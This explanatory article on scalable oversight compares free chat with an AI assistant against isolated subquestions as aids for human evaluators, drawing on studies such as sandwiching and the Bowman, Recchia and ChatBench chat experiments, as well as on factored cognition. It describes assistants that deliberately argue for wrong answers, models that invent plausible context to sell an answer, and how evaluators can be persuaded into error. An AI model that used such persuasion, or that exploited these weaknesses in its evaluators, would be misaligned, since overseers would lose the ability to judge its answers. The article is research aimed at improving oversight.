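# Free conversation or separate subquestions: two ways for AI to help human evaluators

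## Two forms of help and how to compare them

Evaluators, also called judges or raters, decide whether an AI system's answer is right or acceptable. Some compare a model's answers for the company that builds it, which then trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Others test models before release, or are ordinary users deciding whether to act on an answer. Evaluators need help with hard questions, where they may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well. If their ratings are used in training, the company then rewards answers for looking right.

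Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions from eight benchmarks to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Individuals working alone got 43.5% right, and the model got 68.9%. But people are still right on some questions that models get wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to nearly 4,000 safety-related questions. On 12.7% of them, the most common answer among three unaided people was right and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone.

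Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the supervision should keep working once models reach and exceed human ability. Most proposals give the evaluator an assistant, which may be a second AI model or the same model whose answer is being judged. The assistant may be mistaken or misleading, so the evaluator cannot simply trust its answers. The evaluator can talk with it freely or get answers to subquestions that are each handled separately.

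### One question, two forms of help

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. The question gives the English sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" and two candidate translations, which differ only in that A has *klaku* where B has *krixa*. GPT-4 chose A, with the explanation that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". An evaluator who doesn't know Lojban has to decide whether to accept this.

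In free conversation the evaluator can ask the assistant anything, in any order, and each reply can depend on what came before. She might ask why it prefers A, hear that *krixa* means "scream", ask whether the word could also cover crying out in grief, and then ask more about whichever reply seemed doubtful. This lets her follow up on surprises, but the replies are not independent of each other. By the time she asks about *krixa*, she has already heard the assistant argue that it is the wrong word.

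For the other form, somebody first splits the question into parts (decomposition). Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write six checking questions for this item. Two concern the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, two more the opening words and the construction for "can only", and the last two whether a better translation exists and whether some idiom changes the picture. An isolated subquestion goes to a person or a fresh copy of a model that answers or judges it without sight of the other parts. Whoever looks up *krixa* would then not know that anybody had chosen A. Somebody finally builds the overall answer from the partial ones (recombination). This works nicely for the two dictionary questions and badly for the one about idiom, which makes little sense to a person who cannot see the sentence. (The evaluators in the experiment itself saw the whole list next to GPT-4's answer, so their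 questions were separate but not isolated.)

The second form is based on factored cognition, the hope that hard thinking breaks down into what Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls "many small and mostly independent tasks".

### What exactly is isolated

"Isolated" covers three design choices, and an experiment can make one of them without the others.

One way to compare the two forms of help is by how much the evaluator sees. The research organisation Ought (2020) had experts write short arguments about film reviews and then showed each participant only one step of an argument. This prevents a participant from being persuaded by a good story, but also from noticing that two steps contradict each other.

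Another difference is how much the assistant remembers. The chat window that Bowman and colleagues built had a reset button, which removed the conversation from the model's input but left it on the evaluator's screen. Some participants used it to ask the model about each answer choice in a separate true-or-false question, resetting after each one. Because the assistant answered each question without access to the earlier ones, contradictions between its replies helped the evaluator judge how far to trust it.

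The two forms also differ in who chooses the questions. In a free chat the evaluator does, and this takes work. *JudgmentLens* (2026) includes a small exploratory test in which novices used a conversational AI to understand long court judgments. They got answers easily enough, but they still had to decide what to ask, assemble the replies into a view of the case, and find the supporting passages. If the assistant writes the subquestions instead, it spares the evaluator this work but also decides what goes unexamined. Xu and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem even though the model was not trying to mislead the evaluators. Their model-written subtasks gave no gain on three sets of questions about detecting deception, presumably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the speaker was deceiving anyone.

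Several other forms of help fall between free chat and full isolation. A critique is a written statement of a flaw in an answer. In a debate, two experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers in front of the evaluator. Cross-examination means questioning an expert, or a copy of it with no memory of later statements, to expose inconsistencies.

| Form of help | What the evaluator sees | What the assistant remembers | Who chooses the questions |
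|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The question and the whole exchange | Everything since the last reset | The evaluator |
| Stepwise judging | One step of an argument | Nothing; the argument comes ready-made | The writer of the argument |
| Critique | The question, the answer and the alleged flaw | The answer under criticism | The critic |
| Debate | The question and both sides' arguments | The debate so far | The debaters, in some versions also the evaluator |
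| Cross-examination | The original statements and the new replies | With a copy, only what came before the point of copying | The opposing expert or the evaluator |

### Sandwiching

In an experiment on any of these, if the evaluators cannot tell whether an answer is right, someone else must be able to. Otherwise the researchers cannot learn whether the help worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a solution to this problem that has since become standard. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had absorbed far more about symptoms and remedies than the average person on Reddit, but by default it tended to write like a random internet user. The task is to get the good advice out of it without a doctor's help.

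In this design, called sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which the model outperforms lay people but not experts. The lay people try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from the experts, including material the experts wrote earlier. The experts then grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the cycle. They want a method that gets things right the first time without grading, because nobody will be able to grade a model that outperforms the experts.

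Most experiments relax the design, usually by replacing the experts with an answer key. Researchers can also put capable readers in the position of lay people by giving them too little time or by withholding a text that the assistant can read. These shortcuts make experiments much cheaper, but they don't recreate the difficulty of facing an unknown language. A reader short of time can still recognise a decisive quotation on sight, which someone who doesn't know Lojban can't do with a Lojban text.

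The evaluators must also lack the model's knowledge. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 chat experiment and suspect that part of its good result came from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy raises scores as long as people have knowledge the model lacks. It requires no skill at catching the model's errors, and it stops helping as models acquire that knowledge.

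### Accuracy and the correction rate

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of questions the evaluator gets right. Suppose an assistant is right on 75 of 100 two-choice questions. An evaluator who always defers to it scores 75. A second evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, which gives her 67.5 points. She also rejects half of the 25 wrong answers, and since rejecting one of two choices means picking the other, she gains another 12.5 points, for a total of 80. The five-point difference in accuracy doesn't show most of what matters, which is that the second evaluator caught half of the assistant's errors and the first caught none.

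The correction rate makes this visible. It is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the evaluator is nevertheless right: zero for the first evaluator and 50% for the second. Over-reliance is the opposite failure, accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *k* the share of its right answers that the evaluator keeps, and *c* the correction rate, then

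accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

The evaluator does better than accepting every answer only if she fixes more errors than she introduces, which requires (1 − *a*) × *c* to be larger than *a* × (1 − *k*). If the assistant is right 75% of the time and she keeps 90% of its right answers, she must correct more than 30% of its errors. Suppose she corrects 50%, and the assistant then improves to 95% while her rates stay the same. She now scores 85.5 + 2.5 = 88%, seven points worse than if she had agreed with everything. So checking that improves accuracy with one model can reduce it with a better one.

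A correction rate should also be reported with *k*, because on two-choice questions a person who ignores the assistant and tosses a coin has a correction rate of 50%. The second evaluator is good because she rejects wrong answers five times as often as right ones.

Recchia and colleagues report a real case similar to the invented one. Each of 192 participants chatted with a model before answering four two-choice questions, selected so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three. Participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. They corrected the model on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, a correction rate of 37.5%, but the 71% total implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of its right answers.

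Overall accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse. Shi and colleagues compared unaided raters with raters who worked through subtasks. On the one dataset where the researchers report the share, the model had already filled in most of the subtasks. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with this help, but on the questions that the model got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers did not randomise this comparison, so the help may not have caused all of the drop, but a reader who saw only the overall figure would have judged the method a success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a better pattern in fact-checking when they showed raters the assistant's evidence without its verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant was right and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

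The correction rate can also be inaccurate, because researchers usually record the model's answer once, in advance, and the model can answer differently in conversation. In 20 of the 72 apparent corrections in the chat study, the model argued for the right answer when the participant consulted it, so the participant was not overruling it.

### Manipulability and cost

An assistant that deliberately argues for a wrong answer is a harder test than an honest one that makes mistakes. Manipulability is how far a deliberately misleading assistant can sway the evaluator. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that accuracy can entirely fail to reveal manipulability. A protocol in which the evaluator always believes the assistant's answer provides no oversight, yet it scores very well on accuracy with today's mostly truthful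 models.

They instead measure how much better an assistant does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the evaluator gives the true answer after hearing an assistant argue for it, and *p*(false) the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing an assistant argue for it. The score is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false). If she believes the truthful assistant with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since they come from different conversations. If she always believes the assistant, both are 1 and the score is zero. In a small trial on school mathematics, a language model acting as judge scored worse when it could question a lone advocate than when it only read the advocate's argument. The result may not hold for people, but it is a reason not to assume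 that more conversation means more protection.

The two forms of help can be compared by the resources they require, though studies report these unevenly. They include the evaluator's time, the number of evaluators per question, the calls to the model, and any expert labour needed to prepare the material. Having evaluators judge subquestions in isolation tends to require more people. Ought, for example, collected 1,552 judgments to assess 49 short arguments in their longest form. A free conversation tends to take one person's time.

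### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns evaluators to free conversation or to isolated subquestions, using the same questions and the same assistant. The closest study, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, with advice from a prediction model that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice, and another could also open five separate explanations of the advice from a menu. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted conversation, and a fifth, added as a follow-up, discussed them with a language model.

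Accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, with no significant differences between groups, but the groups did differ in how much they relied on the advice. When participants had first decided correctly and the advice was wrong, they kept their decision 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the menu and 11% with the language model chat. The chat took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the menu and 22 for the advice alone.

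This is limited evidence against free conversation, because the menu items were explanations of a single prediction, all open to anyone, rather than subquestions that somebody had answered independently. Each of the other randomised studies tests only part of the comparison. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, compared an AI answer alone with the same answer plus checking questions, and had no chat group in that trial. The two forms therefore have to be compared across studies with different models, questions and evaluators, where a difference of a few points between one study's chat and another's subquestions tells us very little. A change in the correction rate within a single study is better evidence, particularly if it recurs with other evaluators and another model.

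## Evaluators who chat freely with an unreliable assistant

An evaluator knows best what she doesn't understand about an answer, and in a chat she can ask about it. Suppose a model has classified a clause in a property deed as a "negative covenant". One evaluator may need only a definition of the term, while another may know the term but doubt whether it fits the clause. Someone writing help in advance has to cover both needs or guess which one the evaluator will have. In a chat, either evaluator can also ask for evidence she can check herself, or rephrase a question to see whether the replies are consistent.

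Chatting with the assistant takes no preparation, since nobody has to split up the question or train a critic. Bowman and colleagues therefore called it a "trivial baseline strategy" for more elaborate methods to beat. It works only if lay people can get true answers from an often mistaken model just by asking it questions.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Anthropic had trained on human preferences to be helpful in conversation. It was weak by today's standards, so the scores below are of historical interest, but later studies of chat still build on this experiment.

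The researchers used two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, while the model had the whole story in its input.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could use the assistant however they liked, and the instructions suggested asking it for quotations, arguments for and against each choice, or a critique of its own earlier replies. The assistant received the question and answer choices only if the participant typed them in.

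Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them learn which ways of asking worked, but evaluators of a truly superior model would not have this feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have affected scores much, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

The researchers excluded one participant from each group for scoring too high without the assistant. On MMLU, this person scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both outliers beat the model's best result, and a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who know less than the model. Excluding them makes sense for that purpose, but it also removes people whom the assistant might have failed to help and leaves only four people per task.

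| Percentage of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four such people | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the "best of 20" row, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked one version, and the first model used that version to answer. People who chatted with the model beat even this method by about ten points on both tasks.

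The researchers did not report a correction rate, but the accuracy formula gives a rough estimate. If the model was right on 65.6% of the MMLU questions and participants kept all of its right answers, they must have corrected more than a quarter of its errors to reach 75.4%. If they kept only 90% of its right answers, they must have corrected nearly half of its errors.

Confidence rose along with accuracy, and on MMLU it rose more than accuracy did. Participants' average confidence on MMLU went from 54% alone to 80% with the assistant, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The combined vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and it was right on 81% of these. On QuALITY, it was that confident on 89 questions and right on 88% of them. Accuracy was barely lower across all questions, at 78% on MMLU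 and 86% on QuALITY, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from near-certainty about which answers to trust. This is a serious weakness in an oversight method, because an evaluator who is already certain has no reason to keep checking.

### Questioning after a reset

The MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets, while the QuALITY conversations averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets. The time limit probably accounts for much of the difference, but participants also used the assistant differently on the two tasks.

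On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to search the story. They asked for a passage containing the answer and then looked for that passage in the text. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. So they could check a reply without trusting the model, which was unreliable. In one published conversation, a participant asked whether the hero of a space adventure ever gets mugged. The model replied "Yes" and then described him defeating a pirate in a space battle. The participant still chose the right answer.

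MMLU came with no text to search, so participants had to test the model's replies against each other. They found it fairly dependable on single facts but poor at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. It usually accepted a participant's correction, even when the correction was wrong. The instructions also warned that once the model had made a mistake, it tended to give later replies that fit the mistake. For both reasons, replies within one continuous conversation are poor checks on each other.

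The reset button was the remedy for this, and one of the published MMLU conversations shows how it was used. The question described a deed that restricted any later division of some farmland to lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses only. The participant had to say whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. She first described the case without the answer choices, and the model's answer was "restrictive covenant", which was not on the list. After a reset, she asked what each kind of covenant was, and then which of them would fit a restriction on lot size and type of dwelling. This time the model's answer was "negative covenant". She then asked what an easement was, reset again, and entered the whole question with all four choices. The answer was again "negative covenant", which was correct.

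She split the question into subquestions herself, as did the participants who asked the model whether each answer choice was true or false. One of them wrote that a plain true or false left the model less room for "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". Others asked for facts and definitions before showing the model the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not bias their reading of what followed.

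An evaluator can combine the two forms of help by choosing each subquestion in light of the last reply, while the assistant's replies stay isolated from each other. She can also drop a line of questioning that leads nowhere, which a fixed list of subquestions does not allow. But this takes up her own time, and she has to know enough to see what is worth asking.

Resets do not help when the model has learned something false. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of the group in a 1939 psychology experiment. He asked the model for a general account of the experiment and then, in two fresh conversations, whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership produced the most work and whether authoritarian leadership did. The model answered "false" both times and named democratic or "participative" leadership as the most productive.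 He chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

The two true-or-false replies contradicted each other about which leadership style came last. In one, laissez-faire leadership produced the least work, and in the other, authoritarian leadership was the least effective. A suspicious reader could have concluded that the model's knowledge of the experiment was weak, but both replies ranked the same style first, which was what the participant needed to know. Although agreement between fresh conversations is good evidence against a slip or an improvised excuse, the model could still be making the same mistake every time.

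### Longer chats and lower accuracy

Participants' notes suggested that the chats worked because participants cross-examined the assistant. Recchia and colleagues checked this against the transcripts, and also obtained transcripts from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. According to the longer version of the reanalysis, each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. For someone who starts with a 75% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a 68% chance at the original rate and a 57% chance at the replication's rate. In both sets of transcripts, participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. In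 the original data, participants did best when they sent the assistant no messages. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, with an average of about 4.5 before both right and wrong answers.

This counts against the idea that questioning produced the gains, but it does not show that questioning does harm. Hard questions make both long chats and wrong answers more likely, while someone who already knows the answer has no need to type anything. Measuring the effect of one more message would require an experiment that varied the length of the chat on the same questions. The statistical tests also treated about 400 conversations as independent, although the conversations came from four people answering the same 100 questions. That makes the original MMLU result, which was only moderately significant, less secure than it looks. The replication gave a much clearer result.

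A rough calculation shows how much of the success on MMLU could come from the simpler strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspect, answering what one knows and deferring on the rest. People alone scored 57.2%, which is what one would expect if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed blindly among four choices on the rest. If they had instead accepted the model's answer on everything they didn't know, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions too, they would have scored

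0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation is crude, because people often half-know an answer, and the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. So the participants may well have added some judgment of their own. But they could have outscored the model by this much without spotting a single flaw in what it wrote.

The researchers think this strategy was of no use on QuALITY because people can't know what happens in a story they haven't had time to read. Judging by the scores, I would put this less strongly. People alone got 48.6% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so five minutes of skimming must have let them answer some of the questions. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY if people defer to the model's direct answers on the rest, and about 77% if they defer to its best-of-20 answers. The better evidence that people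 were checking the model on this task is that they looked up its quotations, which requires a text they can search and trust.

With stronger models, people have less to add from their own knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on just 8.9% of questions, which is the most anyone could gain by always knowing when to overrule it. People can still gain a good deal by choosing well among AI answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the AI answers on offer.

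### Chat without prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which people's own knowledge would be of little use. This was the study in which people chatting with the model scored 71%, against 75% for the model alone. Each participant got one question on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one asking which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical. Before the chat, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

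The assistant was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI. The longer version of the paper also names GPT-4 when it introduces this experiment, but its method section and the version published in 2026 both give GPT-3.5 as the chat model. GPT-4 wrote the answers and checking questions for the team's second experiment.

In a tutorial that took a median of 18 minutes, the researchers taught participants the methods that had seemed to work in 2022. They advised participants to ask for specific facts, to reset the conversation and ask whether each answer choice was true or false, and to try the question without the answer choices. They also warned that long explanations can be misleading. Participants could take a specific claim from such an explanation and ask about it in a new conversation to see whether the model would repeat it. They were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere. Participants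 spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

The chats raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. Recchia and colleagues also measured how far each participant moved towards the answer that the model had given before the experiment. When that answer was right, the average shift multiplied the odds that participants gave it by about 4.5. When it was wrong, the average shift still more than doubled the odds, so a typical conversation about a wrong answer left participants more inclined to believe it.

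Half of the participants, chosen at random, first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, and then chatted as usual. The idea came from older psychological research in which people judged evidence more fairly after considering the opposite view. Participants who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the others scored significantly below the model's 75%.

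The arguments made a clearer difference on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong. Participants who had read both sides were significantly more accurate on these, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. Their average shift multiplied its odds by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for participants who had only chatted. But the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average, with a Brier score (the squared error of a stated probability, so lower is better) of 0.376 against 0.329. When a model is right three times in four, someone who confidently defers to it gets a good Brier score even without catching any of its errors, so the worse score is a weak argument against showing people both sides.

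The 72 conversations in which participants ended up right although the model's initial answer was wrong show what the questioning achieved. The researchers read each transcript along with the participant's notes:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
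| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

On this count, questioning led to a correction in 40 of the 192 cases where the model had started out wrong, or 21%. The two-choice format may have helped with some of these. An evaluator who notices a contradiction learns that the assistant is unreliable on this question, but not what the right answer is. With four choices, rejecting the assistant's answer would still leave her three to choose from. Contradictions can also turn up when the model is right, which may partly explain why participants rejected so many of its right answers.

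The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 could improve its answers by imitating a participant's questioning strategy. For each participant, they gave the model a transcript of one conversation, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No strategy raised its accuracy by ten points, the threshold for a £6 bonus. Half of the participants knew about the bonus, which made no significant difference to their own results. The best strategy reached 84.9% and came from someone who had held particularly long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think it worked by getting the model to reconsider its first answer at length, much as an instruction to reason step by step does. It was also the best of 192 tries, so its score may be partly due to luck.

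The 2022 participants had knowledge that the model lacked, but this may not fully explain their success, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Surge's participants worked through 100 questions with the assistant, saw the correct answer each time and sent the researchers pages of comments. Recchia's were recruited online, answered four questions and may have been less committed. Participants improved very little during the 2022 experiment, which suggests that practice was not the main reason for its better result, but neither study can rule out a difference in effort.

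### Asking the wrong question

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a larger and more recent study, found a different weakness in free chat. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment, and recruited 650 online workers for its main experiment. Each worker answered some questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. As in the 2022 study, the workers answered questions rather than judging a finished answer. When using the chatbot, they had to send at least one message per question and could not paste the question into the chat.

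| Percentage right | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People chatting with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 |

The last column is for people who could use the chatbot straight away. Others had to try each question alone first, and with GPT-4o their scores were within three points of those in the table. Across both models, this second group used the chatbot to correct 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Even with this help, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone on everything except the moral scenarios, where the difference was not significant.

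Most people who reached a wrong answer after chatting with the assistant had never been given the right one. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message was not a close rewording of the question. People had often asked something related but different, or had left out information that a mathematical problem needed. GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate, but the pattern is strong.

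An evaluator who already has the model's answer is safer in this respect, because she still has it if she words a question badly. But her check can still mislead her. If she leaves out a condition and gets a different result, she may mistake this for a contradiction and reject a correct answer. Resets add to the risk because she has to supply the relevant details again each time.

Rewording can also help. In some conversations, the person found the right answer to a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. The model gave the right answer at some point in nearly half of these conversations (49% with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama), and in about a tenth it moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one. Recchia's experiment had 20 similar conversations, in which the model changed its answer. Such changes are a benefit of chat, but they can happen without the evaluator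 recognising an error.

*ChatBench* also shows that comparisons between people using chat and the model alone depend heavily on how researchers question the model. When GPT-4o could reply only with a letter, it scored about 50% on high school mathematics, and people chatting with it appeared to beat it by 20 points. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 85% and beat them by 15 points. This is less of a problem for Bowman's ten-point advantage, which was measured against a model that had reasoned its way to an answer 20 times. Comparing chat only with the model's direct answers would have overstated its benefit, particularly on MMLU, where the advantage would have been 18 points.

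People compared better with the model's own score when they chatted with Llama, the weaker model. They roughly matched Llama in elementary and high school mathematics, and on the moral scenarios they scored 72% to its 49%, though people working alone did at least as well there. GPT-4o alone was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but people who could chat with GPT-4o from the start were only 9 points more accurate than those who could chat with Llama.

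## Judging an argument one step at a time

The opposite of free conversation is to show each evaluator only a small part of an argument, too little to contain a persuasive case for a wrong answer. For example, one person judges whether two quotations support a claim, and another judges whether that claim, if true, would support the conclusion. A fixed rule then combines their judgments into a verdict. This works only if people can split hard questions into parts that make sense on their own, and if they judge those parts well enough that the verdict is still correct despite their mistakes.

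### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Ought explains factored cognition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that she has their answers immediately. If each copy can hand out 100 tasks too, the second level has 10,000 copies and the third has a million. Such a group could do far more than one person, but its limits are hard to guess. For example, nobody in it could spend a year learning quantum field theory, so the group would have to answer a hard question in that field without any member knowing the subject.

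In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person thinks of useful subquestions for a question, gives each one to a separate copy of a model, and uses the replies to answer the original question. The researchers then train the model to predict her answer directly from the question, so the copies give better replies in the next round. At first the model's replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, she can use it to answer the parts of slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those too.

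Their example of a real use is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Some copies of the model would estimate construction costs, while others would forecast demand or look for groups of passengers whom a design serves badly. The person decides how much each consideration should count. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn from the result if she does even slightly better with the partial answers than the model does alone. The trained model may learn to treat the question as a whole rather than in small pieces.

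The experiments used five artificial tasks, with a program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of a fixed shuffle. To find its position after 40 repetitions, the program asked where 20 repetitions would put it, and then where another 20 would move it. The model learned all five tasks nearly as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues point out that, because a program split the questions, the results don't show whether people can split questions that interest them.

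### Why a smaller input might be safer

The main reason for keeping the pieces small is security, not efficiency. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano uses "attack" to mean a text that would make a conscientious person stop cooperating, perhaps through a clever argument. Adding more people doesn't protect against this, because an argument that works on one careful reader will probably work on ten similar ones. But if each reader receives only pieces simpler than any attack, the group can handle dangerous material without anyone falling for it.

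Christiano offers a rough definition of complexity, which he expects somebody to improve on. Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that a well-meaning person who picks a question at random picks *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is −log µ(*Q*), so a question that hardly anyone would think of is complex. He supposes that half of the time the person picks by thinking of a larger question and taking one of the *N* subquestions that come up in answering it. For a subquestion *Q′*, it follows that

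µ(*Q′*) ≥ [µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …] / 2*N*,

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the larger questions that could lead to it. *Q′* is therefore simpler than the question it actually came from if that question accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is one in 32.

A person who sees only the subquestion must have little chance of guessing the original question. Asking when some event happened passes this test, because the subquestion could come from an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or many other topics. Looking up *krixa* in a Lojban dictionary also passes, but the question about idiom fails because it has to include a sentence that reveals the original question.

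Small inputs are also easier to test in advance. One person working full time, at one candidate attack every 30 seconds, can produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people can produce two million. Christiano expects that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling, so a year of work by those ten people could be equivalent to testing about 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between those sizes the danger begins.

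In what William Saunders calls low-bandwidth oversight, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the evaluator may read only inputs from a small, fixed set and has to pass anything larger on to others unread. He calculates that a set of about 10⁸ possibilities corresponds to ten words of ordinary English, and one of about 10³⁰ to 38 words. In high-bandwidth oversight, she has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much as she can. A table listing her response to every possible input could in principle replace the low-bandwidth evaluator. Saunders uses this to test intuitions, since anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

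Subquestions that are safe to answer separately can still produce a harmful result together. For example, one evaluator might answer what a user values, and another might work out which action is best according to those values. The resulting action is optimised for the first evaluator's rough guess at the user's values, and the user might hate it. Neither evaluator is in a position to notice. Christiano says that whoever designs the split has to understand this danger and avoid it, which he considers an open theoretical problem.

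### What a small input leaves out

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the approach, raised the example of translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence but usually can't explain how in steps that someone else could follow. If each helper sees only a few words, they can't use this skill. Saunders concludes more generally that people have much knowledge they can use only when they see the whole task, and that low-bandwidth oversight has to do without it.

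Christiano accepts that his group of restricted readers would translate worse than one translator, and that after enough splitting it might know no French at all. He thinks this may not matter as long as the group can still reason about where to get help, such as from a dictionary or a human translator. But then the group has to decide how much to trust the translator, who has read the whole sentence. He concedes that this only moves the problem of outside influence elsewhere, but he hopes it will be easier to handle there.

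Christiano also thinks that people underestimate how much can be split. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If challenged, she supports this by claiming that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Three rounds among friends are weak evidence, and the game depends on every dispute ending in something the judge can check at a glance. Saunders came away more nervous about the approach.

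He still thought experiments with looser limits were useful, because if people can't solve problems in pieces of a few hundred words, they won't be able to do it in pieces of ten words either.

### Ten minutes per person

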